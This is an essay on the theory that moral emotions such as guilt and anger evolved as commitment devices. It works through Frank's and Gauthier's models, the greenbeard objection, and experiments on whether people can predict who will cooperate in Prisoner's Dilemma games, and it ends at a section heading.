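# Moral emotions as commitment devices, and what selection favours when minds can be fully read or not read at all

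## The commitment problem and the idea that emotions solve it

A commitment problem arises when an agent would gain from being bound to an act that it will later have a reason not to perform. For example, a borrower whom no court can force to repay finds no lender, even when both would profit from the loan. Since the 1980s some economists, and later psychologists and biologists, have argued that moral emotions evolved because they solve such problems. These emotions, which include guilt, sympathy, anger at cheating and a sense of fairness, change what a person wants to do to others. On this account, they hold people to acts that they would abandon if they only calculated their own interest. Other people can partly see who has these emotions and so can judge whom to trust and whom not to provoke, which means the account depends on how well people can read each other's minds.

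### Two games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of failed cooperation. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and their payoffs (the row player's first) are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns 6 units instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is better by 2 either way, so two calculating players both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on two colleagues at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Letting the players talk first does not help. Each can promise to cooperate, but breaking the promise carries no penalty and still earns 2 units more than keeping it.

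Taking turns does not help either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one helped first will have no reason to return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

A trust game shows how being unable to commit can hurt the person who can't do it. An investor has 2 units of money and may keep them or hand them to a trustee. Money handed over triples to 6, and the trustee then either returns 4 and keeps 2, or keeps it all. A calculating trustee would keep it all. The investor can work this out in advance, so he keeps his 2 units and she gets nothing. If she had been unable to keep it all, he would have invested and ended with 4, and she would have ended with 2. Her freedom to choose later therefore leaves her 2 units worse off.

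It is sensible for her to pay up to 2 units, before the investor moves, for a device that forces her to give the money back, and also sensible to pay up to 4 to escape it afterwards. A commitment device is anything, inside or outside the agent, that makes the agent carry out the later act even though it is by then against the agent's interest.

### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling made this a general point about bargaining: a person can gain by limiting his own options, provided the other side sees him do it. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his army. The enemy then knows that the army will not retreat, and may itself retreat. A merchant limits his options for a friendlier purpose when he signs a contract that exposes him to punishment if he defaults.

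Schelling also described a case in which no such device is available. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but only if she will not go to the police. She promises not to. Both know that the promise will not bind her once she is free, so he cannot let her go. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, which would give the kidnapper something to hold over her. Ridley (1996) remarks in *Virtue is a grace* that few victims have anything suitable to confess.

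Threats raise the same commitment problem as promises. Ridley borrows the economist Robert Frank's example of a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into his wheat. Suing would cost more than the wheat is worth. The neighbour knows this, so a farmer who only counts costs cannot deter him. The farmer would like to be the sort of man who sues anyway, but when the time comes to sue, he would rather not.

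### Feelings as guarantors

In 1987 Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, proposed in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* that emotions could themselves serve as commitment devices. In the same year Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience if he could pick one. His example was blushing, which gives away a lie and embarrasses the liar. But when a deal depends on trust, being known to blush can be a great advantage. Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extended the argument to anger, love and the sense of fairness, and made it a claim about what natural selection had produced.

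Suppose the trustee in the trust game would feel guilty about keeping the investor's money, and would give up *g* units to avoid that guilt. Keeping the money is then worth 6 − *g* to her and returning it is worth 2, so she returns it whenever *g* is more than 4. An investor who knows that her *g* is more than 4 will invest.

Guilt changes the trustee's preferences, meaning what she herself wants, but not her fitness payoff, which measures success under selection (offspring in biology, profit among firms). In fitness terms, she has still given up 4 units that she could have kept. According to the theory, a visible disposition to make such sacrifices can make up for them by bringing her deals she would not otherwise get, even if she doesn't know that it does. Reed and DeScioli point out that people felt disgust at rotten meat long before anyone knew about microbes. Guilt can likewise work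 on someone who has never thought about her reputation.

Guilt does less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it can make a player trustworthy but doesn't help her tell whom to trust. Suppose she feels guilt *g* for defecting on a partner who cooperated, and none for defecting on a defector. If *g* is 3, exploiting a cooperator is worth only 3 to her, less than the 4 she gets from cooperating, so she prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. She still prefers to defect against a defector. Her choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks her partner is to cooperate. She cooperates if she puts that probability above 2/*g*, which is two-thirds when *g* is 3.

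Anger commits people to their threats, much as guilt commits them to their promises. A farmer who is furious enough will go to court even at a loss. A sense of fairness guarantees that a person will refuse bad offers. The usual illustration is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a pot of money and a responder either accepts or destroys the whole pot. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this offers next to nothing. A responder who would rather have nothing than be insulted gets better offers, as long as the proposer can tell. Real responders often reject offers of less than half the pot.

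Experiments support parts of this. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, let players send each other messages and found behaviour consistent with people keeping promises to avoid guilt. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* tested anger with an ultimatum game over one dollar, in which the proposer first saw a written demand and a short film of the responder's face. An angry face drew higher offers than a neutral one when the demand was for 70% of the pot, which proposers had reason to doubt, but made no difference when it was for an even split, which was believable anyway. So anger seems to have worked by making a doubtful threat credible, rather than by frightening or charming people in general. *Credible Threats* (2025) gives a formal theory of the same effect, in which a threat acts on beliefs and emotions and can change behaviour a great deal where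 standard analysis predicts no change.

The responder in the angry-face experiment, however, was an actress whom the researchers had trained to look angry. The result shows that proposers give way to an angry face, but also that a trained person can fake one. This is awkward for the theory, which requires moral emotions to produce a visible signal that people without the underlying disposition cannot easily copy. In his otherwise admiring review, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) doubts that the signal is so hard to fake, citing psychopaths, many of whom appear trustworthy.

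Collins also objects that Frank gives too little credit to plain calculation. A shopkeeper who wants customers to come back has reason enough to be honest, even without guilt. That is right, and it leaves fewer cases that only Frank's theory can explain. The best ones are those that calculation can't account for, such as tipping in a restaurant the diner will never visit again or returning a wallet that nobody would have missed. Ridley reads Frank as saying that such acts are losses that come with having sentiments that are beneficial in other situations.

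### Feeling and outside penalty

In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitments, such as a guilty conscience that holds someone to her word, from objective commitments, such as a signed contract. In a subjective commitment, the agent values the course of action for itself, and the only consequence of abandoning it is how she feels. In an objective commitment, she has done something that exposes her to outside penalties if she changes course, as when a saver puts money into a retirement account that charges for early withdrawal. They class reputation as objective because it exists in other people's minds. Other writers, including the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, count concern for reputation as subjective.

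Fessler and Quintelier object to calling emotions commitment devices. They define a device as an action someone takes to make a commitment stick, and they argue that saying a person uses her own guilt this way splits her into one part that schemes and another that feels. The objection has force against anyone who describes guilt as a tactic, but less against the evolutionary claim, which doesn't require anyone to adopt guilt as a device. People inherit a capacity for guilt, and it spreads or fails to spread depending on how the people who have it fare.

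They also argue that signals from objective commitments are more reliable than signals from subjective ones. This matters a good deal for Frank's theory, because an investor can read a contract or watch the bridges burn, but he has to infer a conscience.

### Transparent, translucent and opaque agents

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), asked how good that inference has to be. He compared two dispositions. A straight maximizer always takes the action that benefits it most at the time. A constrained maximizer cooperates when it has evidence that its partner will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Gauthier then considered agents whose dispositions others can see exactly (transparent), can judge better than chance (translucent), or cannot see at all (opaque). He thought that people are translucent.

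Transparent agents are the easy case for Gauthier. Constrained maximizers recognise each other and get 4 each, while a straight maximizer gets only 2 because nobody will cooperate with it. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) examines the two opposing arguments Gauthier considered for this case. The one he rejected favours straight maximization because defecting yields 2 more whatever the partner does. Gauthier replied that among transparent agents, the partner's choice depends on the disposition it sees.

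The result reverses when partners cannot read each other's dispositions. If a fraction *x* of partners will cooperate, cooperating with an unknown partner earns 4*x* on average and defecting earns 6*x* + 2(1 − *x*), which is always 2 more. An honest disposition that nobody can detect therefore only lowers its holder's payoff.

For translucent agents the answer depends on the error rates. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straight maximizer for its own kind and gets exploited. Everyone can count on 2 from mutual defection. Above that, a constrained maximizer gains 2 with probability *rp* and loses 2 with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, while a straight maximizer gains 4 with probability *rq*. Constrained maximization therefore does better when

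*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as straight maximizers fool them. If only a tenth are, they must do so more than eleven times as often. The required ratio stays above two even when nearly everyone is constrained, so reading people slightly better than chance is not enough.

This calculation leaves out the case where one constrained maximizer cooperates and the other misreads it and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds that case. More fundamentally, Franssen argues that Gauthier's argument that a rational agent would choose to be constrained may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing at once, no one can take *r* as given when deciding.

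Another weakness of choosing a disposition, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is unclear why anyone should expect an agent to carry out an intention once it would gain by ignoring it. An agent that can choose to be constrained can presumably choose otherwise later. Selection avoids both problems. A new variant does enter a population of creatures that follow their existing dispositions, and a person cannot switch off her guilt because it has become inconvenient. Frank's evolutionary form of the theory is therefore more defensible than Gauthier's, at least for creatures whose dispositions are hard to revise.

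Frank's theory still needs the translucent case. If agents were opaque, guilt could not attract partners, so selection would remove it unless it helped its bearer in some other way. If agents were fully transparent, selection would favour commitment, but a rule without any feeling behind it would work as well as an emotion, and a blush would reveal nothing that observers could not already see. Straight maximizers could not pass as honest, so nobody would need to guard against them. Moral emotions seem suited to a world where cheats resemble honest people but observers tell them apart often enough for honesty to be an advantage.

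People evolved with minds that others could partly read, but artificial agents may be much easier or harder to read. The philosopher Peter Danielson modelled players as computer programs that can read and run one another, which is close to Gauthier's transparent case. The theory of program equilibrium now describes which such programs are stable against each other. A large neural network may be close to the opposite case, with workings that neither its makers nor its partners can interpret. What dispositions would training, copying and competition favour in agents that can be fully read, or not read at all?

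## How partly visible honesty can spread

Frank worked out an answer for human beings in a model he published in 1987 and developed in *Passions Within Reason*. The population consists of cooperators, whose conscience stops them from cheating a partner even when nobody could punish them, and defectors, who cheat whenever they can. People pair up for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their payoffs count as fitness, so the type that earns more makes up a larger share of the next generation. The outcome depends on how easily cooperators can find one another.

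### What it costs to check

Frank first imagines a red C on every cooperator's forehead and a red D on every defector's. This is the same as Gauthier's transparent case. Cooperators earn 4 each and defectors 2, so the defectors disappear over the generations.

Without the letters, people pair at random. If *h* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 4*h* on average and a defector earns 2 more, as among Gauthier's opaque agents. Cooperators die out, even though everyone ends up earning only 2.

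Between these two extremes, suppose a cooperator can learn people's types, but only by giving up 1 unit of her payoff to scrutinize them. If she checks, she finds an honest partner and ends with 4 − 1 = 3. If she doesn't, she takes whoever comes along and earns 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. Checking therefore leaves her better off only when 4*h* is less than 3, or when cooperators make up less than three-quarters of the population.

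| Share of cooperators | Do cooperators check? | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | No | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 90% | No | 3.6 | 5.6 |

When cooperators make up less than three-quarters of the population, they check their partners and gain ground. Above that share they stop checking, and defectors gain ground. The population therefore settles at three cooperators to one defector. The two types do equally well there only if cooperators skip the check about a third of the time. Defectors earn 2 when cooperators check and 5 when they don't, for an average of 3. Cooperators earn 3 whether or not they check.

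So defectors survive because other people are careless. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of the model, Frank notes that if defectors could cheat only other defectors, they would earn very little and cooperators would already have replaced them. In a wholly honest population, nobody would have a reason to watch for cheats, so a cheat would thrive. Collins considers this explanation of why honest people and cheats coexist one of the book's successes.

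If checking reduces a cooperator's payoff by *s*, from 4 to 4 − *s*, it stops being worthwhile once the honest share *h* reaches 1 − *s*/4. The population is therefore 90% honest when *s* is 0.4 and 60% honest when *s* is 1.6. As *s* rises from 0 to 2, the honest share falls gradually from everyone to about half. Above 2, a cooperator who checks earns less than a defector, and honesty dies out.

Deducting a fixed amount for scrutiny ignores how many strangers a cooperator must inspect when honesty is rare. If only one person in a hundred is honest, she has to inspect about a hundred strangers to find a partner. If each inspection lowers her payoff by 0.1, the search lowers it by 0.1/*h* on average, where *h* is the honest share of the population. She then does better than the defectors only if more than 5% of the population is honest, so cooperators may never spread if they start out rare.

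### Signals that overlap

No amount of scrutiny makes people perfectly readable, so Frank also gave a version in which the signal itself is unreliable. Each person shows some observable feature, such as a way of breathing, sweating or holding the face. Cooperators score higher on it on average, but the two types overlap. Frank let the feature vary continuously. Three grades with invented figures are enough to show how it works:

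| Signal | Share of cooperators who show it | Share of defectors who show it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 10% |
| Middling | 40% | 40% |
| Poor | 10% | 50% |

Everyone wants a partner with a clear signal, so people with clear signals pair with each other, and the rest pair with people whose signals are about as clear as their own. Suppose also that anyone may decline to deal and earn 2 alone. A cooperator then trusts a partner only if 4 times the chance that he is honest is more than 2, which means she must think he is more likely than not to be honest.

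That chance depends on how common honesty is as well as on the signal. Among people with clear signals, the honest fraction is

0.5*h* / (0.5*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*)).

When 40% of the population is honest, 77% of people with clear signals are honest, so people with clear signals trust each other. Only 40% of people with middling signals are honest, so cooperators in that grade choose not to interact. Cooperators then have an average payoff of 2.54, and defectors 2.31. Defectors do very well when they look honest, but that rarely happens.

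Once honest people pass half the population, a middling face also becomes worth trusting, and four defectors in ten have one. When 60% of people are honest, defectors average 3.31 and cooperators 2.92, so with these figures the population settles at half and half. As in the costly case, people become less choosy when honesty is common, which allows defectors to spread again.

Cooperators gain ground only once they exceed a quarter of the population. At 20%, people still trust a clear signal, but so many defectors show it that defectors average 2.22 and cooperators 2.11. Below one-sixth, nobody trusts even a clear signal, because most of the people who show it are defectors who happen to look trustworthy. Everyone then earns 2, so honesty has no advantage. If there were a signal that no defector ever gave, even very rare cooperators could use it to find each other, because it would be reliable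 however few they were.

### Where a hard-to-fake signal could come from

Guilt might have become common for some other reason before anyone could read it. Frank suggests that moral emotions first spread because they helped people control their impulses. Suppose a person can gain 2 today by cheating a neighbour, but will lose 5 later when the neighbour stops dealing with him. He would do better to be honest, but if he gives future losses only a third of their weight, the 5 feels like 1.7 and he cheats. Even a little guilt at the moment of temptation is enough to stop him, and he gains from it whether or not anyone else can see it.

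Collins uses path dependence to explain why evolution did not make people more patient instead. Impatience may have been useful in other parts of life, so selection would have left it in place and added a counterweight. He adds that this story may not be true. It is useful to the theory because it lets the honest share rise above a quarter without signalling.

On Frank's account, the visible signs came later, as by-products. Strong feeling alters the voice, posture, eyes and facial muscles, and people learned to associate those changes with how the person then behaved. From then on, selection could refine the signs for communication. A sign that begins as a side effect is honest at first because it didn't evolve to persuade anyone.

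Keeping the sign honest is harder. One protection is that the sign is involuntary. A liar who could choose whether to blush would choose not to. Biologists call such a signal an index, meaning one physically linked to what it indicates, as a deep roar is to a large body. The signs of emotion seem to be indices to some degree, but the actress in the angry-face experiment shows that training can weaken this link.

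A signal can also be protected by a loss that falls on those who fake it. With the standard payoffs, this loss has to exceed 4 units per successful deception, because being trusted raises a defector's payoff from 2 to 6. It raises a cooperator's payoff only from 2 to 4. The philosopher Richard Joyce has suggested that moral commitments are believable because they require sacrifice, but a sacrifice that was equal for everyone would deter cooperators before it was large enough to deter defectors.

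Collins wonders whether successful fakers of emotion stay rare because people eventually find them out, and they then lose later deals because their reputation is ruined. He recognises that this would be awkward for Frank's theory, since reputation would then explain much of what the theory attributes to facial expressions.

### The greenbeard objection

The economist Joseph Harrington published a comment on the model in 1989, and Frank answered it. A recurring objection since then comes from biology. In 1964 William Hamilton imagined a gene that gave its carriers a visible mark, the ability to notice the mark in others, and a tendency to help anyone who had it. The gene could spread even if helping left the helper with fewer offspring, because the help would go to others carrying copies of the gene. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as his example of the mark, and biologists now call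 such genes greenbeards.

Real greenbeards exist, mostly in microbes. When food runs short, cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather into a fruiting body. The csA gene makes a protein that sticks them together, so cells without the gene cannot join. One gene produces both the tag and the cooperation, so it is very hard for a cell to have one without the other.

In people, many genes and a long upbringing shape both faces and conduct, so an individual can have the beard without helping. Biologists call such an individual a falsebeard. Falsebeards receive help without giving any, so they spread until the beard no longer shows who will help. The biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued in 2010 that Frank's model depends on a greenbeard, and philosophers have since made the same criticism of other theories that treat morality as a commitment device.

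Frank's model is vulnerable because it leaves out defectors who inherit the cooperators' honest look. Koliofotis, who defends Frank, concedes that the model contains only cooperators who tend to look honest and defectors who tend not to. If a defector with the honest look appears among cooperators who trust it, he earns 6 from each of them, while they earn 4 from one another.

Frank recognised that defectors might mimic the signal, and he had compared such a mimic to the viceroy butterfly, which imitates the monarch, before he related his proposal to the greenbeard hypothesis in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005). He argues that natural selection cannot plan ahead. Copying a complicated signal would take a long series of mutations, and the early ones would not benefit a defector.

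This doesn't rule out cheats who inherit the signal. The viceroy belongs to a different species from the monarch and had to evolve the monarch's pattern for itself, but a human cheat can be the child of honest parents and inherit their honest face without their restraint.

Frank also suggested that cooperators could keep changing the signal so that mimics would always lag behind. Biologists have modelled this as "beard chromodynamics", where a beard is any signal that cooperators use to recognise each other. With random mutation and a well-mixed population, the models tend to produce long stretches of selfishness broken by short bursts of cooperation. A new beard brings no benefit until at least two people have it and recognise it, whereas the first falsebeard, who shows the beard without cooperating, profits at once. Cooperation lasts longer when neighbours are relatives, but then kinship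 explains it. It also lasts longer when people copy the signals of those who are doing well. People may pick up accents or fashions this way, but not blushing, which was a good signal precisely because nobody could blush at will.

Koliofotis offers a better defence, which he calls the red-beard explanation. In a greenbeard model, genes produce the signal and the behaviour directly, so a mutation can remove one and leave the other. Koliofotis argues that in people an emotion produces both. Sympathy, for example, makes a person help and also shows in her face. A mutation that stops her helping does so by weakening her sympathy, which changes her face too. This makes it hard for a mutation to produce a cheat who still looks honest.

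The argument depends on mutations acting only through the emotion. A mutation could instead act between feeling and conduct, producing someone who feels sympathy and shows it but cheats anyway, as most people have done at some time. Koliofotis replies that evolution mostly modifies existing brain machinery, and that mechanisms that share parts are hard to alter separately. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about human brains, and nobody yet knows the genetics well enough to settle it. The red-beard explanation does show that the greenbeard objection isn't fatal in principle, because the objection applies in full only if the signal and the conduct are easy to separate.

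The trust game also shows how guilt in Frank's theory differs from a true greenbeard trait. A greenbeard helps other greenbeards, so the first one has nobody to help and nobody to help it. The first trustee with a visible sense of guilt can benefit without meeting anyone like herself, because even a perfectly selfish investor will hand her his money if he can read her reliably. A falsebeard who appears equally prone to guilt but keeps the money could still ruin her. And if the signal is noisy and the investor has only ever met cheats, he will attribute her honest appearance to chance.

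In the same journal issue as Frank's 2005 article, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, report that people in their experiments predicted each other's choices better than chance. Selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate only when they expect their partner to, and Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that evolution would favour the selfish players. The result fits what can happen when honest and dishonest people give overlapping signals, where a real but modest ability to read people can leave the honest worse off.

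### Which game are they playing?

Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue in *Emotions as Strategic Signals* that Frank's theory needs Gauthier's constrained maximization, and they endorse the game theorist Ken Binmore's criticism that no consistent mathematics can accommodate such a policy. Binmore (2006) likewise treats Frank's appeal to readable faces as a revival of Gauthier's idea, and he traces the dispute back to Joseph Butler's 1726 attempt to rebut Thomas Hobbes.

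The difficulty lies in what a payoff means. Game theorists usually let payoffs stand for everything a player cares about. In that case, anyone who is truly in a Prisoner's Dilemma prefers to defect, by definition. If guilt makes her prefer to cooperate, she is in some other game. The player from the previous section who feels 3 units of guilt shows which one:

| What she wants | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
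|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 2 |

She now does best by matching her partner. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player wants to cooperate once assured that the other will. Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can commit people in assurance games but deny that they can in Prisoner's Dilemmas.

They conclude more broadly that an emotion is a social signal, rather than an inner state that shows involuntarily on the face. In their view, the signal gets its meaning from culturally evolved conventions, and people use it to settle which game they will play with each other. Someone who shows indignation over a broken promise, on this reading, makes it clear that she and her partner are playing the game in which promises count.

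Much of the charge against Frank fails once preferences are distinguished from fitness. The two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in terms of fitness, since the one who cheats a cooperator has more offspring, but their preferences make it an assurance game. Neither has to go against her own preferences to cooperate, so Frank's evolutionary argument does not need Gauthier's principle of rational choice. The criticism does apply where he writes as if a calculating person could decide to have a conscience, as he does in the title of his 1987 paper.

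### Commitment beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma may have been the wrong place to start, Matthijs van Veelen suggests in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), which summarises a review he wrote with Aslıhan Akdeniz. Researchers have published hundreds of models of human cooperation, nearly all about Prisoner's Dilemmas, and most explain cooperation by kinship within groups or by repeated dealings. Van Veelen admits that he wrote some of them himself after Frank's book had convinced him.

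He and Akdeniz think those models fail to explain why people cooperate so much more than other primates. Human hunter-gatherers are about as closely related to their neighbours as chimpanzees are, and chimpanzees also meet the same partners repeatedly. People differ in how they make a living. They plan together, invest now and divide the proceeds later, so one person often has to rely on another who will later have a chance to cheat. Such commitment problems are rarer in other species.

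The standard models also predict the wrong kind of morality. Natural selection among relatives can produce a general kindness, which would explain why trustees return money, or a general spite, which would explain why responders in the ultimatum game destroy a pot and leave both players with nothing. Neither would explain why the same populations do both.

Commitment explains both, and some finer details. Responders reject fewer lopsided offers when a computer made them or when the proposer's only alternative was even worse. Trustees return more when the investor chose to hand over the money than when the experimenters gave them the same sum to divide. A disposition that evolved because it influences other people should vary in this way, unlike a fixed taste for equality, because there is no use in being angry with someone who had no choice.

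Critics can answer that people behave this way in one-off experiments because they evolved in small communities, where they would meet nearly everyone again. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that experimental subjects adjust quite accurately to the probability of meeting again. People who can judge that probability should also be able to recognise when it is zero.

Their account adds to Frank's by separating two ways in which commitment can benefit a person. It can attract better partners, as in Frank's model, or it can change how an existing partner behaves. These effects work in the same direction in the trust game but conflict in the ultimatum game. A responder known to reject low offers gets better ones from a proposer who has to deal with her, but a proposer who can choose will pick someone who accepts less. Visible anger is therefore most useful to people whose partners cannot leave.

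Friendship is a gentler example. Suppose each of two people has an even chance of good luck, worth 3, or bad luck, worth nothing. If only one is lucky, she can share, leaving both with 2. Sharing raises each person's average from 1.5 to 1.75. Before they know their luck, both would like to be bound to share, but if only one turns out lucky, she would like to be released. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that this is why people care so much whether a friend's affection is sincere. It may also be why people help a friend who can never repay them, reasoning that he would have done the same.

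Commitment helps the person who has it, but whether others gain depends on the game. A mafia boss known to burn down any shop that refuses to pay has solved a commitment problem too, and so has a blackmailer. The theory therefore explains vengefulness as readily as honesty.

It also needs partners who can think ahead. A responder's anger at a bad offer won't lead a proposer to make a better one unless he can foresee it. Language helps as well, because people can commit themselves when they need to by making a promise. The economists Ellingsen and Johannesson tested this with a game in which one player could invest 60 kronor, which grew to 100, and the other then proposed how to divide the money. The investor could reject the division. More people invested when investors could threaten beforehand to turn down low offers, and more still when the other player could make promises, which players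 generally kept.

Akdeniz and van Veelen propose to set aside the problem of fakes, because people plainly do behave as if committed, and to ask afterwards how evolution managed it. That is a reasonable order of work, but it leaves the theory without its central mechanism. People might have acquired the same dispositions in some other way, and only evidence that others can see those dispositions would favour Frank's explanation. In a population that includes pretenders, Akdeniz and van Veelen expect neither universal commitment nor a complete absence of it to last, because pretenders would exploit the first and anyone visibly committed would gain in the second. They foresee a permanent contest between the committed, the pretenders and the people who have to tell them apart.

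## Whether people can tell who is honest

Frank's model works only if observers trust honest people much more often than cheats. Since the 1970s, economists and psychologists have measured how well people can tell the two apart, mostly by letting strangers talk, having them play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and asking them to predict each other's choices.

### Thirty minutes with two strangers

Frank and two Cornell psychologists, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, published the best-known of these experiments in 1993. Ninety-nine students met in groups of three strangers and talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promises. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted what each of them would do. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each,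 while a lone defector got $3 and the partner got nothing. The 198 predictions were right about 11 percentage points more often than chance.

This was a demanding test, because anyone who planned to defect had a reason to hide it. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), a companion paper by the same three researchers, describes how they kept choices secret in games of this design. Each player received a single payment that combined the earnings from both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out afterwards who had defected.

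The companion paper also reports that players defected less when they were allowed to make promises. Students outside economics defected in 26% of their choices when promises were allowed and 47% when they were not. For economics majors, the figures were 29% and 72%. Some of the groups without promises also had less time to talk. The researchers estimated that a longer conversation lowered the chance of defection by 9 percentage points, though this could have been due to chance, and that permission to make promises lowered it by a further 24.

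Frank and colleagues taped several of the groups that could make promises, and every player in those groups promised each partner that they would cooperate. If the same happened in the prediction experiment, the students who guessed well must have relied on something other than the promises.

### Better than which guess?

The 11-point figure depends on what "chance" means. Frank, Gilovich and Regan compared their students with someone who guesses at random but predicts cooperation as often as the students did. Suppose three-quarters of players cooperate and observers predict cooperation three-quarters of the time. Random guesses would then be right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object that an observer who predicted cooperation every time would be right 75% of the time. They argue that, by that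 standard, Frank's students did no better than chance, and neither did the students of the economist Jeannette Brosig, who repeated the experiment in 2002 and reported accuracy 8 points above chance.

Their arithmetic is right, but I would not conclude from it that the students had no skill.

When 75% of people cooperate, an observer who trusts everybody is right 75% of the time without telling anyone apart. Frank's theory requires only that observers trust cooperators more often than defectors, which they can do while scoring below 75% overall. The odds ratio measures this skill directly by dividing the odds that an observer predicts cooperation from a cooperator by the odds that he predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means that he cannot tell them apart.

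*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined the odds ratios from six experiments, with about 700 players and nearly 1,400 predictions. In all six, students talked face to face, knew that a Prisoner's Dilemma was coming, and predicted their partners' choices. Brosig's students, who talked in pairs for ten minutes, had an odds ratio of 2.6. Of three new experiments, the first found no skill, with a ratio of 0.9, and the other two gave ratios of 2.2 and 4.0. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. These figures leave out players who openly said they would defect, since their partners always believed them.

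About 79% of the variation in the pooled experiments' results comes from differences between the experiments rather than from sampling error. The highest of the three new ratios came from an experiment in which players learned each other's decisions afterwards, which gave them a reputation to protect. Without that experiment, the pooled ratio falls to 1.99.

### On television and in small talk

Belot and colleagues tested whether observers could judge people who had far more at stake. In the final of a Dutch game show, two players each gave a short speech and then chose to share or grab a pot of money, with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took it all, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The players shared 43% of the time. The researchers showed edited episodes to 169 people, mostly students, and paid them for accurate estimates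 of how likely each player was to share.

On average, the observers rated players who shared as 7 percentage points more likely to share than players who grabbed. When the researchers converted each estimate to a yes-or-no prediction, only 52% were right.

A voluntary promise to share was a much better clue. Players who made one shared 73% of the time, compared with 28% for players who made no promise. But a voluntary promise raised the observers' estimates by only about 5 points, and they could not tell which of these promises were false.

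Sometimes the host asked players outright whether they would share. Players almost always said yes, but only 26% of them then shared. In these cases observers could tell truth from lies, as their average estimate rose by 10 points after a true answer and fell by 4 after a false one. Belot and colleagues suggest that a surprise question makes lying harder to hide. However, only 35 of the 1,672 estimates concerned a true answer of this kind, so the finding is based on very few players.

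Observers do worse when nobody knows that a game is coming. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and only then told them about a Prisoner's Dilemma. About two-thirds of the decisions were to cooperate. The students correctly guessed how their partners had treated them 109 times out of 206, compared with 108 expected by chance. They seem to have assumed that others felt as they did, since 87% of the guesses matched the guesser's own decision towards that partner.

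Ten minutes of conversation did not reveal who was honest, which needs explaining if honesty is a lasting disposition. A defender of Frank could answer that guilt and sympathy respond to particular situations, so a student chatting about her degree has no guilt to show because she is not thinking about cheating anyone. This is plausible, but it narrows the theory. The signal would then be useful only once both people knew that trust was at stake, which is also when a cheat knows to be on his guard.

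### Detecting a lie and judging a disposition

Psychologists have done far more work on whether people can spot lies than on whether they can judge a person's disposition. Belot and colleagues cite a 2008 review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij, which puts the average accuracy of untrained observers at about 54%, where guessing would normally give 50%. The two tasks are different, so low accuracy at spotting lies doesn't necessarily count against Frank.

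In a typical lie-detection experiment, the experimenter tells someone to lie, and an observer judges a single statement. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, for example, showed nurses a pleasant film or a nasty one and told them to describe either one as pleasant. A nurse who lies on instruction has little to feel guilty about, and an honest nurse may obey as readily as a dishonest one. The observer's success is therefore weak evidence about whether he could pick out the honest nurse.

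The investor in the trust game wants to know what the trustee will do with his money. He can draw on their whole conversation, including how she speaks about other people and what she offers without being asked. He may judge her correctly even if she has told no lies, because a trustee can cheat without lying first.

But observers can judge dispositions better than chance without reading emotions. On the Dutch show, women were 19 percentage points more likely to share than men, and observers expected a difference of only 8 points. Someone who guessed by sex alone would have beaten chance, but their success would not be evidence that a conscience produces visible signs.

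Experiments in which players know about the game beforehand mix the two tasks. A player who intends to defect usually has to conceal it, and Manson and colleagues point out that his partner is therefore partly looking for a liar. This may be one reason observers do better in those experiments than they do after small talk.

### Faces, smiles and crossed arms

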